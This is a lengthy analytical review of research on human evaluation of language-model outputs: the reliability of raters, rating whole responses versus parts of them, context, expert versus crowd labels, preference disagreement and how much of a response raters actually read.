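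The table shows the average standard deviation of raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. A lower figure means the raters agreed more closely.

| Summaries | One overall rating | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement comes from the scoring scales. If two raters disagree about two of a summary's 20 clauses, their scores differ by at most 10 points out of 100. The overall ratings for biomedical summaries used a five-point scale, on which any disagreement is at least 20 points out of 100. The two methods also used different raters, which may explain some of the difference.

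The ratings of individual clauses are better evidence that people can do this task consistently. All three raters agreed on 82% of the science fiction clauses and 74% of the biomedical ones, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.74 for science fiction and 0.53 for biomedical clauses.

Both methods rank the summarization systems in the same order, much as Freitag and colleagues found with professional translators. Judging clauses helps mostly because it gives a precise result with fewer summaries, but it also shows where the errors are.

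This design gives every clause the same weight, so misidentifying the murderer lowers the score no more than getting the colour of a coat wrong. It also does not detect omissions, so the summary of *A Promised Land* that leaves out the presidency could get a perfect score for faithfulness.

Krishna and colleagues also tried highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause. They planted errors in 50 clauses and had annotators judge those and 50 unaltered ones. Annotators were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had chosen the highlights by hand. The highlights helped annotators work faster on the first few clauses, but the advantage faded as they got to know the story. Nearly all of the five annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source. To mark a clause as unsupported, an annotator has to establish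 that nothing in the source supports it.

Labelling small units didn't make crowdworkers accurate. In a screening test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to say whether a science fiction story supported a highlighted clause. They were experienced and had the platform's "Master's" qualification, but they were right only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%, with a kappa of 0.71. Although the clause was short, the story was about 5,000 words long. The workers may have skipped most of it or read it carelessly, and giving them a smaller unit to label wouldn't prevent that.

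### Why a random half differs from the first half

Judging every clause is expensive, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been if each rater had judged only a random selection of them. With half the clauses, Kendall's tau between the partial and full scores was 0.78 to 0.89, so the summaries stayed in much the same order. The standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. For the biomedical summaries, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer gave less consistent scores than one overall rating.

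The tau is somewhat inflated because the full score includes the same judgments as the partial one. It shows how well half the ratings reproduce all of them, not how well those ratings measure faithfulness. Judging ten clauses instead of twenty also saves less than half the time, because the rater still has to learn the story. In the highlighting experiment, annotators without highlights took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses and 41 seconds per clause overall, presumably because they had to learn the story first.

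A random half is still much better than the first half. Suppose a summary has 20 sentences and only the 17th and 19th are false. Every rater who stops after ten sentences will score it at 100%, so adding raters won't correct the error. If each rater instead checks ten sentences chosen at random, every sentence is equally likely to be checked. Individual scores may be too high or too low, but their average will get closer to the correct 90% as more raters are added. Random sampling can therefore be acceptable even though skipping the end of a text is not.

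Random sampling works badly when errors are rare. If one of 20 sentences is false, a random sample of ten will miss it half the time, and the score will be 100% or 90% when the true figure is 95%. With two false sentences, the sample misses both about 24% of the time, and with five it misses all of them less than 2% of the time. This limit matters more as models improve. Krishna and colleagues recognised it but thought it didn't matter for the systems of the time, which made plenty of errors.

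Which parts raters check matters especially for preference labels. Suppose a rater checks a random half of each of two long responses, one flawless and the other containing a single dangerous instruction. Half the time, the rater finds the instruction and chooses correctly. Otherwise both responses look flawless and the rater has to guess, so about a quarter of the labels will favour the dangerous response. If three raters draw separate samples, all three will miss the instruction only one time in eight. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that giving each rater a different sample worked better than giving them all the same one.

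### Medical answers rated whole and sentence by sentence

Labelling in parts suits faithfulness because a rater can check each claim against a document. In *LONGQAEVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether rating each sentence also helps with other qualities. They took 100 questions from real patients, each with an answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, with three assigned to each answer.

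The physicians alternated between the two methods, and the researchers randomized the order of the questions. In one method, the physicians rated the whole answer on each quality. In the other, they saw the whole answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. Correctness meant agreement with current medical knowledge, and relevance meant addressing what the patient had asked. Safety meant only whether the answer told the patient about risks and reasons not to use a treatment.

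| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement with sentence-level ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Safety | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

The sentence-level column has two figures because the researchers compared the ratings both sentence by sentence and after combining them into one rating for the whole answer. In the combined rating, an answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant.

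The statistic is Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement as if raters used every category equally often. It therefore doesn't correct for a shared habit of choosing the same category. This matters for correctness, because the physicians rated nearly every sentence as correct. Suppose two raters each called 95% of sentences correct, at random and without reading them. They would agree about 90% of the time, and with three categories their Randolph's kappa would be about 0.86. So the 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, and part of the improvement over whole answers may be because there was less to disagree about.

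Physicians agreed much less about relevance when they rated individual sentences than when they rated whole answers. One patient asked what causes ringworm, and all three answers also discussed treatment. One physician could reasonably mark the treatment sentence as irrelevant because the patient had asked only about causes, while another could consider it relevant because a patient would want to know about treatment next. Both could still agree that the answer as a whole dealt with the question.

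Agreement on safety was low under both methods, apart from a modest improvement in one of the two sentence-level figures. Physicians had to judge whether a warning was missing, which no sentence in the answer can show. They had to decide for themselves which risks a complete answer would mention, and six doctors may disagree about that.

### Short answers, rating time and length

The method also changed how the physicians' answers compared with the models'. On correctness, the physicians' answers averaged 0.78 out of 1 when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when raters judged them sentence by sentence. GPT-4's rose from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. The physicians' answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens against 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a length bias led raters of whole answers to think longer, more elaborate answers were more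 accurate.

That is plausible, because the instructions for correctness didn't mention completeness. But raters may also have marked the short answers down for leaving something out, which could be a legitimate complaint even if it didn't belong under correctness. Sentence-level rating removes both effects, because missing sentences get no rating. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by adding the missing information to some short answers and padding others to the same length with nothing useful.

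Sentence-level rating took nearly twice as long as whole-response rating, averaging 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Bologna and colleagues calculated that rating three sentences per answer would take about as long as rating the whole response. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six, and raters varied less on correctness and safety than they did with whole answers. The same cautions apply as for clauses, and since almost all the sentences were correct, a sample could easily miss an incorrect one.

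The physicians found sentence-level rating harder, but it frustrated them less and they felt slightly more successful. One complained that a highlighted sentence was tricky to judge because it had to make sense in context. The physicians were almost equally confident in their ratings under both methods.

When the physicians rated six answers again at the end, their correctness ratings matched their earlier ones 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences. Different physicians had agreed with each other more on sentences than on whole answers, but six answers are too few to draw a conclusion from this difference.

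Although the study is about long answers, most had fewer than eight sentences. Rating six sentences therefore covers most of the text, and a physician can easily keep the rest in mind. In a ten-page report, by contrast, the sentence that changes the meaning of a recommendation may be several pages away from it.

### Privacy policies, where a smaller window helped

In *Deep Active Learning with Crowdsourcing Data for Privacy Policy Classification*, Qiu and Lie (2020) gave crowdworkers short segments of app privacy policies instead of complete documents. They asked the workers whether, according to the segment, the app collected a certain kind of data, such as the user's location. For an earlier dataset, law students and other trained annotators had spent an average of 72 minutes on each policy.

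In a later version of the study, crowdworkers labelled three policies. Some saw the full document and chose which sentences to label, some saw one paragraph at a time, and some saw segments that a program had selected. The program started from a sentence about the relevant kind of data and added neighbouring sentences on the same topic. "Agreement" in the table is the share of labels on which at least 80% of the workers agreed.

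| What the workers saw | Correct labels | Agreement | Minutes per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 55% | 6.7% | 4.5 |
| Paragraph | 63% | 73% | 2.3 |
| Segment | 78% | 72% | 1.05 |

Workers who labelled full documents were less confused than their very low agreement suggests. They had to choose the text themselves, so two workers could understand a policy the same way and still mark different sentences. The accuracy figures are more informative. If each one comes from 60 labels (20 per policy), the difference between segments and full documents is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between segments and paragraphs could be. The comparison also covers only three policies.

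Workers with the full document seem to have read less carefully. Some labelled "We do not track your location unless we have your opt-in consent" as a plain denial because they had ignored everything after "location". Workers also tended to search for keywords and label the easy sentences they found. Showing workers only a segment removed the temptation to skip text.

Workers agreed with each other about equally often on paragraphs and segments, but their labels were 15 percentage points more accurate on segments. The text they needed often continued into the next paragraph, and workers who are all missing the same sentence can agree on the same wrong label. The best window therefore contained the relevant text, regardless of paragraph breaks. In one segment, the policy defines personal information, then says that the company does "not use this information explicitly", then says that it may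 collect personal information to improve its services. A worker who saw only the first two sentences would probably record a denial.

Crowdworkers did almost as well as law students at labelling segments. Qiu and Lie's project had ten crowdworkers and ten law students label 600 segments, and kept a group's label only if at least eight of the ten agreed. The accepted labels were 98% correct for the crowdworkers, at $0.92 each, and 99% correct for the law students, at $8.20 each. Discarding disputed labels will have raised both accuracy figures, but it removed only slightly more of the crowdworkers' labels (19%) than the students' (17%).

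This result is very different from the 62% that crowdworkers scored on clauses from summaries of science fiction stories. The workers and their screening differed, but so did the amount they had to read. Shortening the unit to be labelled saves little effort if workers still have to read a long source. A privacy segment contained nearly everything needed to label it, whereas labelling a clause from a plot summary required reading a 5,000-word story.

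### Which qualities raters can judge in parts

Raters can judge a quality of a response part by part if each part, together with what they know or can look up, contains all the evidence they need. They can judge false medical claims, ungrammatical sentences and statements about collecting location data this way, and also faithfulness if they read the source. Whether crowdworkers can make these judgments depends on how much they have to read and whether they know the subject, and dividing the response doesn't give them that knowledge.

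Raters who label a text in parts can't judge how the parts relate. Qiu and Lie's project found that 12% of 115 privacy policies had contradictory labels for the same use of the same kind of data. Some policies denied collecting a type of data and later said that the company would share it if the law required. Both labels can be right for their own segments but wrong for the policy as a whole. Similarly, one sentence of a medical answer might recommend two tablets three times a day and another might give a maximum of four tablets a day, and each could seem reasonable on its own. The changing app name in the 2018 translation experiment was also an inconsistency between parts.

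Emphasis and relevance also depend on the whole text. A summary may spend half its length on the first chapter even if every sentence is accurate and well written, and a digression that is useful in a long answer may waste space in a short one. A rater who has read everything can at least see the proportions, but reading everything takes time.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because a rater may miss them even after reading the whole response. A reader of *A Promised Land* would notice if a summary left out the presidency, but a patient who asks about an acne drug may not know that the answer should mention birth defects. Bologna and colleagues suggest giving raters a checklist of risks. Raters could then search the text to answer questions such as "Does the answer say that the drug can cause birth defects?" An expert could write one checklist per question for crowdworkers to apply to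 many answers, but they would miss any risk the expert forgot.

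## Chat responses labelled by crowdworkers and by experts

Crowdworkers and experts who rate chat responses can rarely ask the user what they wanted, whereas translation raters can check a translation against its source. They may not know what the user said earlier, or facts about the user that never came up in the conversation. Researchers have supplied each kind of missing information to see whether the labels change. Others have compared crowdworkers' labels with those of experts who judged the same responses.

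### Film recommendations without the earlier conversation

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, varied how much of a conversation crowdworkers saw before judging one response in it. They used 40 dialogues in which one person wanted a film to watch and another recommended some. A typical dialogue had 10 or 11 messages averaging 14 words, so even the full dialogue was only about 150 words long.

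Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the relevance and usefulness of responses in separate tasks, with three workers per response. In the relevance task, they decided whether the recommended film matched the user's request. In the usefulness task, they also saw the user's next message, in which the user might accept or reject the suggestion, and rated on a three-point scale how much the response helped the user.

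In three conditions, workers saw none, part or all of the conversation before the current exchange. In three others, they saw the current exchange and a substitute for the earlier messages. One substitute was the first message in which the user stated a preference, which a program found by searching for phrases such as "looking for". OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other two, a description of the user's need and a summary of the dialogue.

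| What workers saw besides the current exchange | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier dialogue | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier dialogue | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first stated preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's description of the need | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the dialogue. Those who saw none of it also called more responses relevant. If a user asks for "another one like that", a worker who doesn't know what "that" refers to has no reason to mark the suggestion down. Siro and colleagues think such workers tended to give the response the benefit of the doubt.

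Workers who didn't see the earlier dialogue also rated usefulness higher, but of the three amounts of dialogue shown, the full dialogue led to the lowest agreement on usefulness. Sometimes the earlier messages and the user's next message gave conflicting evidence about whether a response was useful. For example, the recommender might suggest a film that the user had already mentioned seeing, and the user might reply that they would watch it. One worker could count that as a success and another as a wasted suggestion. Workers who didn't know about the repetition had less reason to disagree.

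More worryingly, usefulness labels from workers who saw no earlier messages matched those from workers who saw all of them only 15% of the time. Two groups choosing evenly at random from three options would match about a third of the time, so the extra context seems to have shifted the labels in a consistent direction, not just added noise. Yet workers within each group agreed fairly well. A developer who collected labels only from workers without the earlier messages would see a kappa of 0.64 and have no reason to suspect that better-informed workers would usually choose differently. For relevance, the two sets of labels matched 61% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%.

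With only 40 responses, the kappas are imprecise. The difference between 0.70 and 0.75 means little, and even the rise from 0.53 to 0.70 could be partly due to chance. Siro and colleagues also had no ratings from the original users, so they couldn't establish which labels were right.

The user's first stated preference probably worked well because users in these dialogues tended to want the same kind of film throughout. In a long chat about a program whose requirements keep changing, the first message could mislead the rater. GPT-4's substitutes did worse. They sometimes misrepresented the order of events, and workers complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions. A current model would probably write better ones.

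### Supplying what the user never said

Even the complete conversation may not contain what a rater needs. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare language models. GPT-4o classified 76% of them as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information, with some queries in both groups. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the queries needed more context.

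For each of these queries, the researchers had language models write an average of about nine follow-up questions with possible answers. They then picked one answer to each question so that the answers described a consistent but invented user. Workers on Prolific compared responses from three pairs of models under three arrangements: neither the models nor the raters had these questions and answers as context, only the raters had them, or both did. Three raters judged the responses to each of 100 queries for every pair and arrangement.

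The table shows how often a majority of the raters preferred the first and second model in each pair. The remaining comparisons were ties, and the researchers left out queries without a majority.

| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
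| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 49% / 34% |

Giving context to the raters alone didn't change the winner in any pair. The winner changed in two pairs when the models also had the context, but by then the raters were reading different responses. The reversals therefore suggest that some models adapt to a user better than others, more than they suggest that raters had misjudged the original responses. The statistical evidence for the reversals is also weak. GPT-4o went from 33 wins against Gemini's 40 to 48 wins against 30, a change that is borderline significant by a rough test.

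Context affected the judgments of language models more than those of people. When only the judges had the context, the winner changed in all three pairs, although one pair was almost tied without it. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the models systematically check whether a response meets each stated condition, and so pick up small differences that people treat as a tie.

Agreement among the human raters rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points with context, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. The significant increase was for Claude and Llama, from 66% to 75% when both the models and the raters had the context.

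These percentages are less impressive than they look because they measure how many of the three raters made the most common choice for each query. Raters choosing at random between response A, response B and a tie would score about 63%, or 75% if they never chose a tie. Without context, the real raters scored between 66% and 71%. These figures aren't comparable to the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labelers, which measured how often two people made the same choice.

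Before stating a preference, raters who had the context also went through the follow-up answers and marked whether each response satisfied them. This checklist, much like the one that Bologna and colleagues suggested for medical risks, may have helped as much as the information did. Raters agreed 77% to 83% of the time on queries where one response satisfied more of the conditions than the other. The checklist could also explain why raters with context gave style, tone and length as reasons 5 to 7 percentage points less often, since someone who has just checked nine conditions will naturally mention those instead. A group with the context but no checklist would help separate the two effects.

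### Empathy rated by experts, crowdworkers and a language model

Extra context doesn't help raters who can't recognise the qualities they are asked to judge. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal difficulty and another tried to be supportive. They took 50 from each of four datasets, each with its own rating questions, which covered 21 components in total. The conversations were fairly short, with median lengths from 72 to 385 words.

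The experts were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three are authors of the paper. They answered the same questions as the crowdworkers. Three language models also rated the conversations, and the main results use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The table gives weighted kappas for some of the components. Weighted kappa penalises large differences on a rating scale more than small ones. The first column of figures gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts, and the other two compare the crowd's and Gemini's ratings with the median expert rating.

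| What the raters judged | Between experts | Crowd and experts | Gemini and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
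| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to judge whether the supporter had really understood. Crowdworkers often departed from the experts even on the visible behaviours, although they did well on warmth. Across all 21 components, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the figures for the separate components support 0.33.)

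Gemini's ratings were closer than the crowd's to the experts' on 18 of the 21 components. However, Gemini's instructions included an account of empathic communication based on the research literature and three examples that experts had already scored, while most crowdworkers had little or no training. The comparison with human experts also favors Gemini, because its ratings were compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less erratic than the single expert's ratings used to assess each expert.

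Gemini's median also hides a serious weakness, because the model agreed with the experts about dismissiveness barely more than the crowd did. A developer who replaced crowdworkers with a language model because of the overall figures would gain little on this component, even though dismissing someone in distress could do real harm.

One dataset contained conversations about problems at work. In 48% of those where the median expert found the response dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers, one called it validating, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, one thought it showed understanding,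 and one called it dismissive.

The 48% includes every conversation in which at least one crowdworker dissented, so it doesn't mean that crowdworkers got these responses wrong half the time. Some conversations had as many as 11 workers, but each had only three experts, so there were often fewer chances for an expert to dissent.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. Kumar and colleagues suggest that workers may have credited supporters for meaning well, while the experts judged what the supporters wrote. The study also can't rule out that workers put in less effort. Even after up to an hour of training, workers in one dataset agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another on whether a response explored the person's feelings. In another dataset, averaging the ratings of several workers didn't bring them up to the experts'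 level either.

However, experts may not be the right people to judge whether a response made someone feel understood. Expertise gives them less authority over that than over errors such as a wrong date in a translation. In one dataset, the people who had described their troubles also rated how the responses made them feel. For six components, their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11).

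Kumar and colleagues caution that the people seeking support and the crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness. Two generous groups will agree more with each other than with a stricter group, even if neither is good at telling helpful responses from unhelpful ones. The experts' labels are therefore more suitable for testing whether a model follows established advice on supportive listening, while the crowdworkers' labels may better predict how much people will like its responses.

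### Judging answers from a search system

The case for crowdworkers is stronger when they judge qualities that any reader can see. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and writes an answer that cites them. For each of 65 topics, they took three answers by human writers and three by GPT-4o, all about 250 words long. Five Prolific workers compared each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow and which covered more aspects of the topic.

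The judgments were cheap, at about 6 cents each, but the workers initially agreed very little, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. Agreement was highest on breadth and depth of coverage (0.28 for both) and lowest on consistency of writing style (0.11). On overall quality, it was 0.17.

The researchers then used a program called MACE to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the worst quarter, which raised the average alpha to 0.41. They also set aside the 21% of pairs on which the workers did not reach a majority on most of the questions. Alpha on the remaining pairs was 0.48, which Gienapp and colleagues consider reliable by the standards of earlier research.

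Both filters raise agreement almost by construction. MACE scores workers without using correct answers, relying largely on how well their labels match other workers' labels. If most workers favour the more fluent answer and only a few check the facts, MACE could rate those few as incompetent. Removing the pairs that workers disagreed on makes the remaining labels more consistent but doesn't make any of them more accurate.

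A comparison within the study is more convincing because both conditions used the same competence filter. After filtering, alpha was 0.21 when workers scored single answers and 0.41 when they compared two. Workers also seem to have distinguished between the seven questions rather than marking the same favourite each time. They agreed as much in the second half of a questionnaire as in the first, so there is no sign that fatigue made their labels less consistent.

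The workers may still not have read everything. They took 25 minutes on average to complete a questionnaire of 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair. The researchers treated 120 words in 20 seconds as fast reading. At that speed, two 250-word answers take about 83 seconds to read, which leaves 17 seconds for seven questions. The researchers rejected questionnaires completed in under 10 minutes, but a fast reader could take 10 minutes and still read only about half of each answer.

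Three of the paper's authors judged 30 of the difficult pairs as experts, to test whether only crowdworkers struggled with them. Their average alpha was 0.03, compared with −0.07 for crowdworkers on the difficult pairs, so the experts couldn't agree either. The answers in these pairs were probably too similar to rank. The experts judged only difficult pairs, so the study doesn't show whether crowdworkers match experts on the other 79%.

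The seven questions also left out factual accuracy and faithfulness to the cited documents, because workers would have had to compare each answer closely with its sources. The workers preferred GPT-4o's answers to the human ones on most questions, but a well-organised answer could have won even if it contained an invented claim. The study therefore supports using crowdworkers to judge clarity and apparent coverage while someone else checks the facts.

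GPT-4o also judged the pairs and agreed very little with the crowd's filtered labels, with alphas between 0.00 and 0.16. Gemini did far better in the empathy study, but the researchers gave it examples with scores and compared it with experts. GPT-4o had no examples and was compared with the crowd, so the low agreement doesn't show whether the model or the workers judged badly.

### How much disagreement is a matter of taste

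Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that much of the low agreement between workers reflects real differences in what people want, rather than a defect in the labels. They examined two preference datasets in which several workers had judged each pair of responses. Most of the responses were to requests from real users.

MultiPref contains 10,000 response pairs, and four of its 189 Prolific workers judged each pair. It determined workers' expertise by whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. This is a much looser standard than in the medical or translation studies, since a law degree doesn't help someone judge an answer about antibiotics. HelpSteer2 contains 12,000 pairs, and three to five workers from a pool of about 1,000 judged each pair.

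Workers preferred different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers studied samples of these disagreements to identify possible causes. The table lists the main ones except refusals to answer, which caused many more disagreements in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2. A disagreement could have several causes.

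| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors other than errors influence over 75% of disagreements. They are surely right that taste matters. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The responses are 356 and 53 words long, and two attentive people could easily prefer different ones.

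But two raters could also disagree because one of them stopped reading the long response after the second paragraph. Both cases would look like a disagreement about length. The researchers assigned causes by inspecting the examples, not by giving raters missing information and seeing whether they changed their minds. If the researchers missed a subtle factual error, they would have attributed the disagreement to something more visible, such as format. They also agreed only moderately with one another's classifications, with a kappa of about 0.6.

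Some of the other causes aren't purely matters of taste either. When a prompt has two valid readings, the user usually meant one of them, and a rater who knew which one might choose differently. The right technical level depends on how much the user already knows. Raters in these cases may lack context, like those who judged answers about coffee without knowing anything about the drinker's health. The 75% is therefore not an estimate of how much disagreement would remain if every rater had read everything and knew what the user wanted.

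Most reward models give each response a single score, which can't represent disagreement, whatever its cause, and engineers often train them on the majority choice. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between two responses' scores was not a useful sign of disagreement, though in principle it could be small when people are divided. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that people agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5, and the single-score models got between 0.40 and 0.49.

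The researchers' alternative is a reward model that learns from every worker's label and predicts an average score and a spread for each response. Suppose response A's average score is 1 point higher than B's. The model treats a difference of less than half a point as a tie, so it counts a rater as preferring B only if B scores at least half a point higher. If the difference between the scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 7% of raters should prefer B. With a standard deviation of 3, about 31% should, even though the averages are the same.

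This model got an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the standard models did. A variant that predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing, but it would still misjudge many pairs.

Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one common judging method named a winner in 74% of the divisive pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. This can penalise a model for handling an unclear question sensibly. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in a benchmark called WildBench and found six unclear requests where one model had asked for clarification instead of answering. The model that asked lost five times. The sample is tiny, but a model that asked the coffee drinker about blood pressure might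 also lose to one that guessed.

Predicting the spread of labels also doesn't reveal why raters disagree. If half of them prefer a short answer, a developer may want to offer both styles. If half of them missed a dangerous error in the long answer, the developer should follow the raters who noticed it. Both cases could produce the same split of labels, so training a reward model on the labels alone wouldn't teach it to treat them differently.

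## What raters read when two responses are shown side by side

Preference labels don't show how much of a text the raters read, so researchers have started to record how raters read. De Langis and colleagues did this in November 2025 for the PreferRead dataset. Three raters judged each of its 1,000 pairs of responses. The 300 raters came from Prolific, and each earned $3 for completing a tutorial and judging ten pairs.

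### How mouse movements become reading times

The interface blurred all the text and revealed only a small patch around the mouse cursor, so raters had to move the mouse along the lines to read. The software logged when the cursor entered and left each character. The researchers then worked out reading times as follows:

1. They added up the time spent on a word's characters to get the length of each visit to the word.
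2. They discarded visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably just passing over, and visits longer than four seconds, when the rater had probably stopped reading.
3. They added up the remaining visits to get the total time spent on each word.

Word coverage is the percentage of words that a rater hovered over for at least 160 milliseconds. Even careful readers should score well below 100%, because they barely pause on words like "a" and "the". On average, raters covered 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. The researchers dropped the 1.9% of trials with coverage below 10%, some of which may have been accidental clicks.

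### Where raters stopped reading

Raters rarely skipped words near the start of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one. These averages seem low given the coverage figures, since missing 45% of a 140-word response would mean skipping about 63 words. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted skipped words, so the difference between the two averages is more informative than either average alone.

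De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters spot the weaker response early and stop reading it. That can be sensible, since a response that gets the question wrong in its first paragraph is unlikely to get better. But a rater whose attention drifts halfway through a good response may also reject it because they never reached the best part. Under either explanation, raters would skip more of the responses they reject. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing raters the text they had skipped and asking them to choose again.

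Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% ended on the response they chose. Raters seem to have re-read more often to confirm a preference than to reconsider the other response.

### Reading habits and agreement

Krippendorff's alpha for the raters' choices was 0.25. If raters chose the left and right responses about equally often, this means two raters agreed on about 62% of pairs. Raters matched the dataset's original label 59% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The original label came from a single crowdworker, so either the rater or the crowdworker could have been wrong when they disagreed.

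The researchers compared pairs of raters who agreed with pairs who didn't:

| Average for each group | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between the prompt and the responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Word coverage | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Overlap between the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The differences in moves and reading time were statistically significant, but the other two weren't. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, while looping (going back and forth between the two responses) was more common among those who disagreed. Both associations are weak. With about 3,000 pairs of raters, the reported test results correspond to correlations of around 0.06.

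Looping back and forth between responses probably doesn't cause raters to disagree. When two responses are almost equally good, raters hesitate between them and are also more likely to disagree. Forbidding raters to go back would leave those pairs just as hard to judge.

### Why similar coverage doesn't make skipping safe

Coverage was almost the same whether raters agreed (0.58) or disagreed (0.57). De Langis and colleagues take this to mean that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality, but agreement is a poor measure of quality here because two raters can miss the same error.

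Suppose response A looks better than response B until its last paragraph, which recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Raters who reach that paragraph choose B, and the rest choose A. If only 10% of raters reach it, 90% of the labels will be wrong, but two raters will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). They will agree just as often if 90% of raters reach it and only 10% of the labels are wrong. Agreement is lowest, at 50%, when half of the raters reach the paragraph.

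Coverage also doesn't distinguish a rater who reads 57% of the words throughout a response from one who reads the first 57% and stops. The difficulty of the pairs could hide any tendency for thorough readers to agree, because raters may read more of a difficult pair and still disagree about it more often.

A better test would be to put the same error near the start of some responses and near the end of others, then count how often raters choose the flawed response. As a remedy, De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later part of each response. Some raters would only search for the answers, but they would still have to look at that part.

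Missing text can also lower agreement, particularly when raters can tell it is missing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, had four annotators mark 48 model responses to mathematical and medical questions as correct, incorrect or erroneous. A length limit had cut off ten of the responses. The average kappa between annotators was 0.63 for the complete responses and 0.14 for the truncated ones.

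Ten responses is a very small sample, and the annotators were judging correctness rather than preference. They may also have disagreed more about how to judge an unfinished answer than about its content. If a derivation is right so far but never reaches a result, one annotator could call it correct and another erroneous. By contrast, someone who skips the end of a complete response may not realise that they have missed anything important.

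### How far the results extend to longer responses

PreferRead leaves out the longest items, and its responses averaged under 150 words. Raters probably skip more of a ten-page report, but PreferRead can't show how much more, or whether headings and summaries change which parts they read.

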